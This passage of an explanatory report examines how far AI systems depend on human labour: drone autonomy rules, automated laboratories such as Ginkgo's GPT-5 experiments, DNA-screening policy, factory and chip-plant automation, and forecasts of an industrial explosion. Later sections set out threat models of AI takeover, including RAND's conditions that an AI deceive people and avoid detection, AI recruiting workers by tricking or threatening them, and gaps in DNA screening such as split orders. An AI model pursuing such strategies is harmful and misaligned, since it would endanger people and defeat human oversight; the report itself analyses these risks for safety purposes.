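RAND's proposals concern civilian robots. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the ordinary laws of war apply to them, including the duty to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Since 2014, governments have discussed further rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The experts in these talks had until the end of 2026 to settle the elements of a possible new agreement. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single country can block them. Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have supported work on new rules, but the Assembly's resolutions are not binding.

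American policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive permits such weapons but requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most need approval from senior officials. CSIS reports that Ukraine has no formal legal definition of autonomous weapons, and that Ukrainians often use the term for any unmanned machine. A Hornet that finds its own target would appear to meet the American definition if no operator has to confirm the strike.

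Military analysts give practical reasons to keep people involved. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a navigation error during a 200-kilometre flight could lead a drone to threaten civilians or its own side. Requiring a person to approve each target would also make it harder for an AI to misuse the weapons. But approval requires a working radio link when the enemy is trying hardest to jam it, so an army that follows this rule will lose drones that an opponent without the rule would not.

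Checking whether armies obeyed such a rule would be very difficult. A drone that waits for a pilot to confirm an attack can have the same hardware as one that doesn't, and an army could switch a drone from one mode to the other by changing its software. Limiting the hardware would be about as hard, because a guidance module needs little more than a camera and a cheap chip. The Decoder reports that one Ukrainian company mass-produces these modules for $50 to $100 each.

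## Automated laboratories: GPT-5 at Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use over the internet. They submit an experiment as code or through a form, robots carry it out, and the laboratory sends back the data. One of the main difficulties for an AI using drones is finding a crew to unpack and launch them. A cloud laboratory would avoid this difficulty because it already employs people to keep its machines supplied and working for any paying customer.

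Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, opened its laboratory to customers through a web browser in March 2026. According to Ginkgo Bioworks (2026), a scientist can describe a procedure in ordinary language, and an AI agent immediately estimates whether the laboratory's roughly 70 instruments can run it and what it will cost. An AI that can use a browser could ask for the same estimate. The company invites customers to submit procedures "for development", so its staff presumably must still set up a new kind of experiment before the robots can run it.

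### Coscientist and the A-Lab

Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built an early system of this sort, Coscientist, in 2023. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment manuals and write code for a robot that measures out liquids. Given a short request, it planned and ran two kinds of reaction that join carbon atoms, and obtained the intended products. People still moved the plates between machines. The chemistry was already in textbooks, so Coscientist was evidence that a language model could operate a laboratory, but not that it could make discoveries.

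That year, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried the harder task of making inorganic materials that nobody had made before. Computer calculations supplied 58 targets. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. After 17 days, the team reported 41 successes.

In 2024, a group that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London reviewed the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found serious errors in the automated X-ray analysis. They also thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds, with atoms arranged less neatly than the calculations had assumed. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could have analysed the samples better, but said the aim had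 been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

That is a reasonable defence of the robots, but it leaves the more important problem unresolved. If a laboratory misidentifies its products, it will base its next experiments on the mistake and make more mistakes the faster it works.

### How GPT-5 designed the experiments

Ginkgo and OpenAI avoided this problem by choosing something easy to measure. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much a mixture has produced by its brightness. The mixture is hard to improve because it has many ingredients and changing one can alter the effect of another.

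Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. GPT-5 designed a batch of plates. A plate has 384 tiny wells, enough for 78 different mixtures with four copies of each, plus samples for comparison.
2. A checking program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out, for example because an ingredient was unavailable. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed, since some would fail.
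3. Other software turned the surviving designs into instructions for the robots.
4. The robots filled the plates, kept them warm while the reaction ran, and measured the glow.
5. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries with new hypotheses, and designed the next batch.

The laboratory completed six rounds in six months, and the last three took two months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues report the same total, but elsewhere they count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates and do not explain the difference.

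GPT-5 designed the first round without any experimental results. Before the fourth round, staff gave it internet access, data-analysis software, more detailed measurements and a recent paper by Olsen and colleagues describing the cheapest mixture then known. Costs fell sharply in that round, but staff had also just improved the cell extract and DNA used in every mixture, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to GPT-5.

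### How much cheaper the protein became

The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for Olsen and colleagues' mixture. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the protein that a litre yields, and both numbers improved:

Olsen and colleagues: $1,676 ÷ 2.4 grams ≈ $698 per gram

GPT-5's best mixture: about $1,283 ÷ 3.04 grams ≈ $422 per gram

The 40% saving probably overstates GPT-5's contribution. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen and colleagues' mixture. Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed both at lower amounts than Olsen had used, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them. If GPT-5's mixture had needed as much of each as Olsen's, the protein would have cost roughly $530 a gram at the same yield, a saving of about 24%. That figure slightly understates GPT-5's contribution, since getting a good yield from less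 extract is also an achievement.

Both prices come from reactions in small tubes, which Ginkgo's staff filled by hand for the final comparison. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. Ginkgo also tried one of the better mixtures on twelve other proteins and detected nine of them. All the paper's authors are current or former employees of the two companies. The paper had not been peer-reviewed by June, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

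Cheaper protein does not improve AI, so this experiment did not contribute directly to any of the three feedback loops. But its data might, because the laboratory produced almost 150,000 measurements, which Smith and colleagues consider enough for reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding good results.

### What the staff still did

Smith and colleagues describe the human work as mainly preparing, loading and unloading materials. Their list of who did what suggests this was a lot of work. Eight people loaded and unloaded the machines and did the manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Others grew bacteria for the extract, made the DNA and mixed stock solutions. Ginkgo's employees also wrote all the robots' procedures, so GPT-5 could decide what went into a well but not what the robots did with the plate.

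Some of this work required judgement. When GPT-5 wrote in its notebook entries that identical mixtures were giving very different results, staff changed several solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. Staff also bought the ingredients GPT-5 proposed where they could find them, but most of the enzymes it proposed were not for sale.

Software did most of the checking and missed serious flaws in only two of the 480 plates. One design overfilled the wells, and the other left out nearly everything the reaction needed because of an arithmetic error. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock but still need people to fix the robots.

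All this gives staff many chances to notice a strange experiment. But a technician who loads bottles for a paying customer may not know what the mixtures are for, and the program that checked the designs at Ginkgo tested only whether the robots could carry them out.

### AutoDNA

The strongest result of 2026 is probably AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November. According to Playtech's *Inteligența artificială conduce singură un laborator din China*, several AI agents plan its experiments and coordinate more than 20 types of instrument, while robotic arms move the samples. Sometimes a researcher only has to describe the goal. In separate tests, the agents had to identify a mutation associated with cancer and encode a message in DNA. 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that the work involved more than 11,000 experimental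 steps.

AutoDNA's agents organise the sequence of operations, a job people did at Ginkgo. This is an advance towards a laboratory that an AI could use for many purposes, but people still supply the chemicals, maintain the equipment and supervise. The two tests measure the agents' ability to run experiments more than their ability to make discoveries.

A yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has a better claim to discovery, though on a smaller scale. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* reports that the laboratory's software generated 1,933 hypotheses about how yeast copes with chemical stress. Robots tested some of them and found several effects that scientists had hardly studied. People set the limits of the research and did some of the physical work there too.

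### Where the time goes in one experiment

Ginkgo's robots usually left a plate to react for 20 hours, and a cleverer AI would have had to wait just as long. Smith and colleagues do not publish times for the rest of the cycle, so the other figures below are assumptions for one small batch:

| Stage | Hours at present | With instant thinking | With instant thinking and no queue |
|---|---|---|---|
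| Analysis and design | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Queue and preparation | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Incubation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Filling and measuring plates | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **60** | **48** | **24** |

An AI that thought infinitely fast would make this research only 1.25 times as fast. Removing the queue as well would make it 2.5 times as fast. If the experiment used a cell culture that took two weeks to grow, the whole cycle would last 376 hours. Instant thinking would then save about 3% of the time, and combining it with removing the queue would save about 10%.

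The actual rounds took much longer than 60 hours. The last three took about 20 days each, so a 20-hour incubation was only about 4% of a round. The last round had 128 plates, and if the busiest instrument spent 15 minutes on each, it would need 32 hours to process them all. Ginkgo also used the same machines for other work, and when the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours.

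With no delays between stages, each round might have taken two or three days, and all six about two weeks instead of six months. That would be more than a tenfold speed-up before the reaction time became the main limit. However, much of this speed-up would have to come from more machines and from robots that could prepare the materials. Faster thinking would help with delays that came from staff writing software or deciding what to change.

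An AI's thinking speed matters more when experiments are shorter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American system that makes tiny light-emitting crystals in flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes. An AI that spent another six minutes thinking after each experiment would halve that pace.

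### Ways round the waiting

Laboratories can run many experiments at once, as Ginkgo did with thousands of mixtures in each round. This helps most when no experiment depends on the result of another. But there are too many possible mixtures to test them all, so choosing well still matters. Twenty ingredients at just three levels each would give about 3.5 billion mixtures, nearly 100,000 times as many as the laboratory tested. Materials are also expensive. Smith and colleagues say that materials cost more than staff in an autonomous laboratory.

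A more capable AI might need fewer rounds by choosing better experiments. The Ginkgo work offers some support for this. Before seeing Olsen and colleagues' paper, GPT-5 proposed several of the ingredients that had made their mixture cheap. But staff had another language model grade the designs in the first three rounds, and the best mixtures came from designs with low grades as well as high ones. Costs continued to fall in the two rounds without grading. Smith and colleagues did not run a conventional optimisation program on the same equipment, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 chose better than much simpler software would have.

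Even an excellent choice of what to try has to be tested, and a biomedical test answers only part of the question, as Zitnik notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). An AI that cut six rounds of testing to two would save two-thirds of the waiting time, but it could not eliminate testing.

Simulation could do that in principle, but it works best where scientists already understand the system. The A-Lab dispute is a warning about relying on it elsewhere, since critics blamed calculations that assumed too much order in the materials. A simulator for Ginkgo's work would have had to predict a tenfold difference in yield between a tube and a well. AI may well produce better simulators, but it would need many real experiments to build and check them, so simulation would probably speed up research more late in a takeoff than at the start.

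Asharq Al-Awsat reports that algorithms already propose new materials faster than laboratories can test them. If so, more AI reasoning would mostly add to the backlog of untested materials, and an AI would need more laboratories to get results sooner.

### Screening customers and DNA orders

A laboratory can stop working for a customer by not loading the next batch, and hardly anything else depends on that batch, but its staff first have to know that something is wrong. The most serious danger is that a person or an AI could use such a laboratory to help make a dangerous virus or toxin. OpenAI acknowledges that its results may have implications for biosecurity.

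Most existing safeguards apply to synthetic DNA. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a supplier compares the sequence in an order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer seems suspicious. The comparison is the more useful check against an AI with a false identity, because it works the same way whoever places the order. But it needs regular updates. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep* describes a 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past screening software in computer tests. The software's makers issued fixes before the study came out.

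Screening in the United States was voluntary at first. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private groups developed screening software for DNA companies. In 2024 the government required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but a 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace those rules.

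The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA
- verify their customers and report suspicious orders
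- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines will have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

Very little of this is binding yet. The government is phasing the policy in, and it takes full effect in October 2027. It also leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who worries that buyers could spread their purchases over several suppliers, so that no single supplier would see the whole order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules for benchtop machines do not cover the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford still calls compulsory, verified screening real progress, though he doubts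 that the agency responsible for the technical standards will have enough money.

Congress could extend screening to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would move towards that. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, as did leaders of companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

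Customers can also order from other countries. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Britain has only issued guidance so far, although *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (The Straits Times) reports that ministers are considering a law. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign suppliers may start screening to keep their American customers.

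Cloud laboratories get much less attention. NTI's account of the new policy doesn't mention any duty for them to ask what a customer's experiment is for. A rule the US Treasury proposed in October does name "cloud lab infrastructure", according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*, but it covers American investment in foreign technology. DNA screening would catch a customer who needed a dangerous sequence from a supplier that screens, but the laboratory's own staff would have to recognise the danger in hazardous chemistry, or in any other experiment that used no synthetic DNA.

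## Automated factories and chip plants: what still needs people

A laboratory like Ginkgo's can find out how to make something, but making it in quantity requires a factory. An AI would also need factories to make robots, spare parts and, eventually, new chips. Many factories are far more automated than any laboratory, and a few companies claim to run theirs with nobody inside.

### Industrial and humanoid robots

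An industrial robot is usually an arm bolted to the floor that repeats movements somebody has programmed. The world's factories had 5 million of them in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed more that year than all other countries together:

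| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| **World** | **over 600,000** | **+11%** |

China has about 2 million robots in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Japan had 450,500 in 2024, according to the federation's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). Makers of electrical goods and electronics were the biggest Chinese buyers in 2025 and installed 96,400 robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

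The number of robots in operation grew by about 410,000 in 2025, roughly 190,000 less than the number installed, so nearly a third of the new robots only replaced old ones. Robots have not replaced most factory workers. South Korea has the most robots relative to its workforce, with 1,220 for every 10,000 employees, or about one for every eight, according to the federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*.

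A robot arm cannot walk over to a broken machine and fix it. Humanoid robots might eventually do such work, but their exact number is unknown. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). IDC, another research firm, estimated about 18,000, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*.

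Estimates for the first half of 2026 disagree even more:

- WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100, a count by Smart Analytics Global.
- Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000.
- TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports IDC figures that imply a total above 24,000.
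- ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone.

The firms may define humanoids differently, but all the counts show very fast growth. Omdia forecast 38,000 shipments for 2030 in *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024). Counterpoint now expects more than 50,000 in 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*.

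Few of these robots work in manufacturing. By Counterpoint's count, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and 13% to manufacturing. That 13% is about 2,900 robots in six months, when factories were probably installing over 300,000 ordinary industrial robots. WAM reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, but "commercial" could include robots rented to dance at events. United Daily News reports that AgiBot's robots do work on production lines for electronics and car parts.

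In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about what is holding humanoid robots back. Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks the main problem is their software. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, thinks their hands are too clumsy and they break down too often. He also points out that a simpler robot can usually do 90% of a job more cheaply if a person puts a box of parts next to it. This arrangement suits the factory's owner, but an AI trying to do without people would still have to replace the person who brings the parts.

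### FANUC's unattended factory

The best-known factory without staff belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots near Mount Fuji. In 2003 the magazine *Business 2.0* reported that robots there had been building other robots since 2001, at about 50 a day, and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. A FANUC executive told the magazine that the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

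People still repeat the 30-day figure, though it is more than 20 years old and no outside observer seems to have timed such a run. The figure seems unlikely to cover the whole process. The factory would finish 1,500 robots in that time, so it would need to have the parts for all of them at the start and room to store the finished robots. The parts include circuit boards, cables and the precision gears in a robot's joints, which FANUC buys largely from specialist suppliers.

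The claim is much more believable for cutting metal parts. A robot takes a rough casting from a rack, clamps it into a machine tool and later removes the finished part. The machine tool selects its own cutters and can swap a worn one for a spare. A group of these machines can keep working until the castings or cutters run out, the racks are full, or a fault occurs that software cannot reset. Robots can also assemble motors and bolt heavy sections together. Threading cables through a robot's arm is harder to automate because a cable bends differently every time, and robot makers have generally left this job to people.

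People also do most of the work that makes an unattended run possible. They restock the racks, clear metal shavings and replace worn bearings. FANUC sells software that predicts when a robot's parts will fail, but somebody still has to replace them. Machine tools can switch between parts that engineers have already programmed, but a new product usually needs new clamps and grippers, which engineers have to test before letting the machines run unattended.

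Claims about newer factories need similar care. Xiaomi says its phone factory in Beijing can run around the clock in the dark and make 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. Many articles misreport this as one every second, which would be more than 31 million a year. Xiaomi's figure also mostly covers assembly, because the chips, screens and batteries come from other factories.

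In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests a stricter test of automation, based on how far an industry's output would fall if nobody could work in it. She thinks output would still fall by 100% in every major sector. She calls the point when machines could first keep some production going by themselves, however badly, "adequacy". FANUC's factory would fail this test even if the 30-day claim were fully true, because it would be using up stocks that people had prepared.

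### How a chip plant works

The chip plant is the hardest case, and the one an AI could least do without. Chips start as wafers, thin discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, as machines add layers of material, print patterns on them and etch parts away. People rarely touch the wafers, which travel in sealed boxes of up to 25. Small vehicles carry the boxes along ceiling tracks, and software decides which machine each box goes to next.

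Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest patterns. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce light, and mirrors direct that light onto the wafer. A machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs around $200 million or more. Tin gradually dirties the mirror nearest the droplets, so technicians have to replace that mirror periodically. ASML keeps thousands of people near its customers' plants for jobs like this, and it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

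Even when every machine works, many of the chips may not. The share that do is called the yield. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in 10,000, about 90% would survive. If each step ruined one in 1,000, only 37% would. Large chips are especially vulnerable because each has more room for a defect. A standard approximation is:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 90% for a phone chip of one square centimetre and about 44% for an H100, which is just over eight square centimetres. If the number of defects doubles, the phone chip's yield falls to 82% and the H100's to 20%. Real yields for AI chips are higher because manufacturers can sell a chip with its faulty sections switched off. But a lapse in cleanliness that a phone company might tolerate could still ruin a large share of AI chips.

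Engineers keep yields up by finding the causes of defects, which may lie outside the plant. In 2019, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, found that a bad batch of photoresist had damaged its wafers. Photoresist is the light-sensitive liquid that takes the printed pattern. The company expected the damage to reduce that quarter's revenue by about $550 million.

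Much of what these engineers know is not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants working again. In *Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng expects chip production to depend on human cooperation for at least a decade, because an AI can't extract this knowledge from people who refuse to help. Cotra replies to Lee that companies would already have trained AI systems on such knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

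TSMC delayed production at its first advanced plant in Arizona, partly because it could not find enough skilled workers, and brought in experienced staff from Taiwan. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the plant's early yields were slightly better than those at similar plants in Taiwan. TSMC moved the knowledge to a new site within a few years, so estimates of decades look too pessimistic, but it also moved experienced people there.

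The materials also come from a few places. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist. The food company Ajinomoto makes the insulating film inside the packages of nearly all high-performance processors. Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles that manufacturers melt silicon in.

Shortages have not been as disastrous as this concentration suggests. Ukraine produced about half of the neon that chipmakers used in their lasers until Russia's invasion stopped production in 2022. Chip plants kept running because they had neon in stock and people found other suppliers.

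### What would stop first if the staff left

Suppose everyone who works at a chip plant walked out, while the power grid and the suppliers carried on. No company has tried this, so the times below are rough estimates:

1. **Within hours**, machines would begin to stop because of jammed wafers, vacuum leaks and other faults that need a person's hands.
2. **Within days**, so many would have stopped that few wafers could get through every step. Nobody would be there to connect deliveries of chemicals either.
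3. **Within weeks**, the plant would run short of chemicals and its waste tanks would fill up. Any wafers still moving would have more and more defects.
4. **Within months**, the remaining photoresist would spoil.

The second estimate depends on how often machines break down. If machines run for an average of 200 hours before they need a person, and faults occur at random, 89% would still be running after a day and 43% after a week. A wafer that visits hundreds of machines would almost certainly get stuck long before the last machine stopped.

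Restarting a chip plant is slow even with all the staff present. After a winter storm cut power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the plant took several weeks to return to normal.

If everyone disappeared, electricity would probably fail before any of the later stages. Most power stations need fuel deliveries or regular attention, and a data centre's backup generators usually have enough fuel for a few days. Existing AI chips could last much longer, five to seven years according to an essay by AI Impacts, but they would be useless without power.

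### RAND's four conditions

Michael Vermeer, the lead author of RAND's warning about hijacked robots, also led its 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

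The team found no plausible way for an AI to do it with nuclear weapons, and could not rule out disease. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists four things the AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection

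Vermeer says that an AI that did not meet all four conditions would fail. Chip plants come closest to meeting the second condition, since software already directs the wafers and most of the machines. An intruder who controlled that software could ruin months of production but could not keep the plant running for long, because people still have to replace parts such as dirty mirrors.

The third condition is far from being met. In RAND's disease scenario, a pathogen kills most people and the AI then has to find and kill isolated survivors. Vermeer notes that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. RAND expects the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people have died, which fits the evidence from chip plants. An AI that released such a disease today would probably lose its power supply before it could kill the survivors.

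The condition is less convincing for the climate scenario, in which the AI secretly arranges the production of a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. These gases remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would go on heating the planet after the AI had stopped working. The Sociable lists large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction as requirements for this scenario, but not the ability to survive without people. An AI might still have to keep factories running as society began to collapse. But if it could make enough gas beforehand, three of the four conditions might be enough.

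RAND also considered only the risk of human extinction. An AI could kill billions without killing everyone, and an AI seeking power might have no reason to kill anyone.

### Why needing people restrains an AI

An essay by AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to pursue them, which takes electricity, repairs and eventually new chips. People currently provide all of these. The AI might believe it could take over this work, but it couldn't be sure without practising. Humans would find it much easier to spot that practice, such as an AI running its own chip plant, than to tell whether the AI was lying about its intentions.

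This restraint doesn't stop an AI that doesn't care what happens after it reaches some short-term goal, as the essay acknowledges. It also gives the AI a reason to keep people alive but not to leave them in charge. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical work.

The workers might not even know whom they were working for. An ASML technician who repairs a machine at TSMC can't tell what the chips will eventually run. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could use human infrastructure for as long as it needed to, and use existing robots to build better robot factories until it no longer needed anybody. This seems right about the starting point,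 since an AI can rent or steal the use of things that people maintain. But it passes too quickly over the transition, because the better factories would need materials and repairs from the same people until the very end.

Refusing to maintain an AI would be a slow way to stop it in an emergency. Cutting off the supply of new chips would leave it with the ones it already had. ASML can reportedly disable its chipmaking machines remotely, but that would also only affect future chips. Cutting the electricity would be far quicker, but if the AI had copies in many places, many other customers would lose power too.

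### How automation would weaken the restraint

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. She thinks this is more likely than not by early 2036. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. Their forecasts differ partly because Lee has watched delivery robots and driverless cars spread slowly even after they worked, while Cotra expects much more capable AI to speed up the engineering.

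Whether an AI is fully self-sufficient may matter less than how many people it still needs. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people. If an AI could get one person in 10,000 to work for it by paying, tricking or threatening them, it would have about 800,000 workers worldwide. That would be far too few for today's supply chain but plenty if it needed only 1,000.

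Lee thinks the number of people needed probably couldn't fall to thousands for a long time, because the jobs are so spread out. If a robot in a Chilean mine can do all but 1% of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. Recruiting people at random would not supply the right skills in the right places. But Cotra suggests that an AI might get by with unskilled people if it could tell them what to do through an earpiece, and Lee accepts that this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything.

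Automation would also give an AI a legitimate way to practise running a chip plant. The argument from AI Impacts relies on people noticing an AI that tries to do this, but it wouldn't look suspicious if TSMC had bought the AI for that purpose. Cotra expects companies to race to automate their plants because demand for AI chips is growing faster than TSMC can build. Lee is less sure, since machines already do most of the routine work and engineers' wages may not limit output.

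If she is right, the restraint could disappear without anybody deciding to remove it. A company that replaces its night shift with robots saves the wages, while everyone bears any extra risk from a misaligned AI. General-purpose robots would be the best suited to repairs, but RAND worries that an attacker could take them over with a software update. Forethought points out that many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure, so building it faster could make a takeover happen sooner.

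Cotra wants researchers to map everything that AI production depends on, from mines to power stations, and estimate how many people could stop working without affecting production. This would be difficult, but a rising number would give some warning that the need for human workers was becoming a weaker restraint. Counting robots would not, because a plant can add thousands of them and still need the same few engineers to keep it running.

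## How fast machines could build more machines

A factory that depends on scarce engineers can expand only as fast as its owner can find more of them. If robots could do the engineers' work, as well as the mining, construction and repairs, factories could build more factories without waiting for people. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. It extends the chip-production feedback loop to all of industry. Its speed can be measured by its doubling time, which is how long the number of robots or the amount of machinery takes to double.

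Like Chan and colleagues, Davidson and Hadshar expect the software loop to start first. They also expect it to run faster. A company with a perfect design for a humanoid robot would still need years to make a million robots. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots become twice as cost-effective every one to four years, and that AI algorithms do so in a year or less.

### From directed workers to nanotechnology

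Davidson and Hadshar, who call their work a rough research note, divide the industrial explosion into three stages. It begins with AI-directed human labour, in which people do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI watch what they do and correct them as they go. The AI would also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

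2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10

The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker, and the best firms produce about 3 times as much as the average firm. The extra manual workers would be people who had lost office jobs to AI. Forethought's summary suggests that all this could happen within a few years.

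The factor of 3 looks too high. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, a post by the researcher Damon Binder, uses American data in which a plant more productive than 90% of its rivals gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the variation between plants seems to come from things an AI could change, such as management. Replacing 3 with 1.5 would reduce the total gain to sixfold, and counting only a third of the 50% improvement would reduce it to less than fivefold. Twice as many workers would also need more machines and materials. In a chip plant, the machines already limit output, so better instructions for the staff could not increase it anywhere near tenfold.

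Even a fivefold gain would be enormous, and this stage needs hardly any new equipment. Billions of people already carry suitable phones, so an AI could start giving them instructions as soon as it was good enough at planning. People could end this stage by ignoring the instructions, at least while other employers would still hire them.

Once people can't work any more efficiently, robots would gradually replace them until fully autonomous factories could make everything, including more robots. A large set of factories would make parts for the machines that make parts for other machines, and only the whole set, not any single robot, could copy itself.

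The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on the scale of atoms. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double within hours, fruit flies within days, and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think robots might eventually double in days or weeks. The animals are evidence that fast reproduction is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build a machine that reproduces as fast as a fruit fly and can also make a steel mill. Estimates for autonomous factories that use today's technology are more useful.

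### Two simple estimates of the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method asks how long factories would take to produce their own value. In 2022, American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and added about $2.6 trillion of value. (The note prints both figures in billions, which would make American manufacturing smaller than many single companies.)

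$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

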